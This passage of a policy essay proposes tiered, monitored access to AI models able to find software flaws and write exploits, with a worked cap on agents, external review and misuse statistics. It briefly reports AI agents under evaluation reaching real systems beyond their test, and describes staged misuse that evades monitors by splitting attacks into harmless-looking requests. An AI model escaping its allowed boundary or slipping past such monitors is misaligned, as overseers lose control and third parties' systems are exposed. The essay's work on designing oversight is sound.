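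Structured access mainly asks how to prevent misuse. Differential access also asks who should benefit first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) defines it as shaping access to advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders have an advantage, and describes three approaches:

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders |
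| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities | Several tiers of users, with more freedom for those the developer trusts |
| Deny by default | Capabilities that could give criminals the power of a state | A few carefully chosen defenders |

A developer would set access limits partly by the model's skill, which the report scores from 0 to 6, with 2 equivalent to an apprentice and 5 to a moderately resourced state. If a model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the developer should base its restrictions on the 5. It would also consider how securely each defender could use the model and how much society depends on that defender. A maker of widely used software might get early access because fixing its software protects many other organisations.

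The most restrictive scheme in *Asymmetry by Design* would let very few people operate the model. The model's owner, perhaps a government, would use it to test other organisations' defences as a service. Many organisations would still benefit, but the owner could learn about weaknesses across the whole economy.

Defenders have found many flaws in early use. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security. ETV Bharat notes that the data came from only some partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the number of high- and critical-severity flaws in the public CVE list rose to more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

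Finding a software flaw does not protect anyone until somebody fixes it. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic has described the volunteers and others who maintain open-source software as a major bottleneck. A test for widening access should therefore measure repairs as well as discoveries.

Later proposals disagree about who should run the tiers. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that developers design their programmes without a full view of the threats, while the US government has classified intelligence. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would put regulators in charge of the tiers, base them on what users want to do, and cap the model's capabilities. War on the Rocks calls for verified and logged access for qualified defenders at federal agencies, critical infrastructure operators and cleared contractors,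 with emergency onboarding during a major incident. Emergency onboarding is particularly useful because an organisation under attack cannot wait two weeks for a decision.

### Who gets left out

Restricting a model can make defenders less safe if attackers get similar tools anyway. *Asymmetry by Design* calls this an offensive overhang. In June 2026, more than 100 security experts and executives made a similar argument when they asked the US government to lift its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). Although the signatories had reason to want better tools, a restriction would do little to stop an attacker who already had an equivalent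 model.

The organisations that most need help are often the least likely to qualify. Water utilities, schools and hospitals attract attackers but may lack even basic security. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, a security executive at Aisle, warns that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and others. Location matters too. CyberScoop reports that the roughly 150 organisations Anthropic added to Glasswing in June came from 15 countries. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers in countries that do not offer the required certificate.

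Access alone may not solve this problem. A water utility with one IT employee may have nobody to check the model's findings or install the repairs. Lawfare argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered a concrete strategy for turning access into defensive capacity for the organisations that need it most. An access tier should therefore reserve places for firms that serve small organisations and include funding for some of the repair work.

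If developers decide who gets access, they can choose which security firms get ahead. This is one reason to let the government decide instead, but its decisions could be political. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an AI agency modelled on the FDA could be captured by industry and could punish companies out of political favour. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about the government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies early access to advanced models. Whether a company or a government decides, it would help to publish the criteria, give reasons for each refusal and allow appeals.

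### Where the comparison breaks down

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's classifiers, user checks or logs. Nobody can recall every copy of a file the way NHTSA can order a fleet of robotaxis to stop. Provisional deployment therefore works only while the model stays on computers that the developer controls. A regulator should treat publishing the weights as permanent and demand the evidence beforehand. Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce serious risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. Thieves could also copy the weights, so a limit on users needs strong security for the model as well.

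**Concentrated harm.** A careless robotaxi company causes harm roughly in proportion to the miles it drives, but one malicious user can cause more harm than thousands of honest ones. Average harm per request then says little about the next request. A cap can still reduce the chance of admitting such a user. Suppose one approved user in 10,000 is an attacker:

chance of at least one attacker = 1 − 0.9999^users

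If one in 10,000 users is an attacker, the chance of having at least one is about 5 percent with 500 users, 39 percent with 5,000, and more than 99 percent with 50,000. Beyond that, adding users barely changes the chance, so the developer has to limit what any one account can do and how long misuse can go unnoticed.

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached real systems outside their test. A limit that applies only to customers would not prevent such incidents before release. The vehicle and drug rules also cover testing. California requires permits for test vehicles, and in the United States a drug needs investigational status from the FDA before trials in people. An AI limit should likewise start with the first test in which a model could act on a network, and should include a cap on the number of agents and a way to disconnect them all.

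*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether FDA-style approval, with mandatory tests and a regulator's veto, would suit advanced AI. A drug company tests a specific molecule, and regulators know many of the ways it could cause harm and can usually tell who is developing it. An advanced AI model is harder to define, its harms are harder to predict, and many companies may modify it or build it into products.

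Their argument is strongest against a single approval for everything a model might do. A tier can cover a more narrowly defined product, such as one version of a model with a stated set of tools and safeguards. Changing any of these could require another review, as Zoox needed permission to change its vehicles' capabilities. But a narrow definition does not make an unknown harm measurable, so a regulator should not use this year's clean record in cybersecurity to widen access in biology.

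Carpenter and Ezell also explain that drug companies have an incentive to cooperate because most of their future profit depends on new products that the same regulator has to approve. AI developers release new models even more often, so a regulator with a similar veto would have plenty of leverage.

**Developers judging themselves.** Companies have a reason to set lenient limits and to decide that they have met them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework only 25 percent for evidence that its deployment safeguards would be sufficient, because the framework left that judgement to an internal body. An outside reviewer could correct this weakness in current practice. The US government became involved in choosing customers for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that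 officials had not finished the vetting framework.

The reviewer also needs reliable access to the models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute will again be able to test leading models before release, after the US government told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them until US officials judged them secure. A legal duty to give the reviewer access would be harder to reverse than an informal agreement.

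Restricting access to a model probably delays attackers by months rather than years. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones, though the gap for hacking skills may be different. How useful the delay is depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose they find 10,000 serious flaws in the first week and owners fix 400 a week. After 17 weeks, when attackers got a similar model, 3,200 flaws would still be open. If owners could fix 600 a week, they would finish just in time. The restriction is therefore much more useful if someone also pays for repairs.

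### A worked tier for a strong cyber model

The example limit below covers a hosted model that can find software flaws and write exploits with little human help. The numbers are illustrative, and no developer or regulator has adopted them.

| Part of the limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Exposure unit | Agent-hours: one agent at work for one hour |
| First number | 200 agents at once, with up to 5 in each of 40 organisations |
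| Boundary | Systems on an approved list that the organisation has proved it controls, with no destructive or self-spreading code and no live safety systems |
| Users | Up to 10 named people per organisation |
| Reports | Serious incidents within 24 hours, and use, alerts, flaws and repairs every month |
| Widening test | A review after 100,000 agent-hours |
| Withdrawal | Immediate for a suspicious account, with an appeal within five working days |
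| Expiry | 26 weeks |

The first number depends on how many agents people can supervise. Suppose each agent triggers an alert every ten hours and staff need 15 minutes to review it. One reviewer can then handle 40 agents, and ten reviewers can handle 400. The tier starts with 200 agents so that the reviewers can still keep up if alerts double, just as a robotaxi company needs spare remote assistants during a power cut.

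An agent pauses when it triggers an alert. It also has to stop safely, because stopping halfway through a change could leave a customer's system broken. Agents should therefore work on a test copy of the system where possible and save a way to undo each change.

Under the earlier assumption about attackers, there is about a 4 percent chance that at least one of the 400 users is malicious. A panel whose members are mostly from outside the developer chooses the organisations and publishes its criteria and approval rates. It reserves 10 of the 40 places for firms that protect hospitals, schools and small utilities, and keeps 5 free for emergencies.

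The developer sends its reports and logs to an independent reviewer, who can inspect them at any time and publishes monthly totals. The reports list incidents, the model version and the number of agent-hours, so outsiders can calculate incident rates. The reviewer also hires testers to misuse approved accounts, without telling the monitoring staff when. For example, the testers use stolen logins or split an attack into harmless-looking requests.

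After 100,000 agent-hours, the reviewer applies this test:

| Measure | Double to 400 agents | Stay at 200 | Cut to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times an agent reached a system off the approved list | 0 | 1–2 | 3 or more |
| Staged misuse attempts that monitors missed, out of 100 | 0–2 | 3–9 | 10 or more |
| Serious flaws that owners fixed within 45 days | At least 70% | 40–69% | Less than 40% |

As in the robotaxi test, the tier must pass every measure to grow, and one result in the last column is enough to shrink it. An average of about 50 agents running at once would reach 100,000 agent-hours in 12 weeks. If none of them escaped the approved list, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 3 escapes per 100,000 agent-hours. If the reviewer will accept at most 6 escapes in the next stage, the tier can use 200,000 agent-hours, which is why the cap doubles. The developer also has to double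 the number of reviewers.

The staged attempts provide evidence about attackers, which a clean record from honest users cannot. Monitors that miss 1 percent of attempts have a 92 percent chance of passing this part of the test. The chance falls to 12 percent if they miss 5 percent, and they will almost certainly fail if they miss 10 percent. The repair measure prevents the tier from adding to a list of known flaws that nobody has time to fix, because a thief who stole that list could use it to attack thousands of systems.

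The test cannot rule out a rare disaster. If disasters happened once every million agent-hours on average, there would be about a 90 percent chance of seeing none before the review, and an 18 percent chance of at least one in the next 200,000 agent-hours. This is the main reason to keep network and tool limits on dangerous actions even after several good reviews.

The developer can suspend an account immediately, but it cannot widen the tier by itself. If someone uses the tier for a real attack, all agents in the tier stop until the reviewer knows whether the same method would work from other accounts. Honest customers can continue routine work on the ordinary model in the meantime.

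Access under the limit expires after 26 weeks even if the review is late, although the reviewer may extend it once for four weeks. An exempted vehicle maker would have to stop a factory if its permission lapsed, but these customers would only return to the ordinary model. A new model starts again at 200 agents unless the reviewer finds that its skills and safeguards have barely changed.

The reviewer can also end the limit early if an open-weight model performs as well on the same tests. Attackers could then use that model without any checks, so the cap would mostly hold back defenders. The developer would keep its logs and its ban on attacks.
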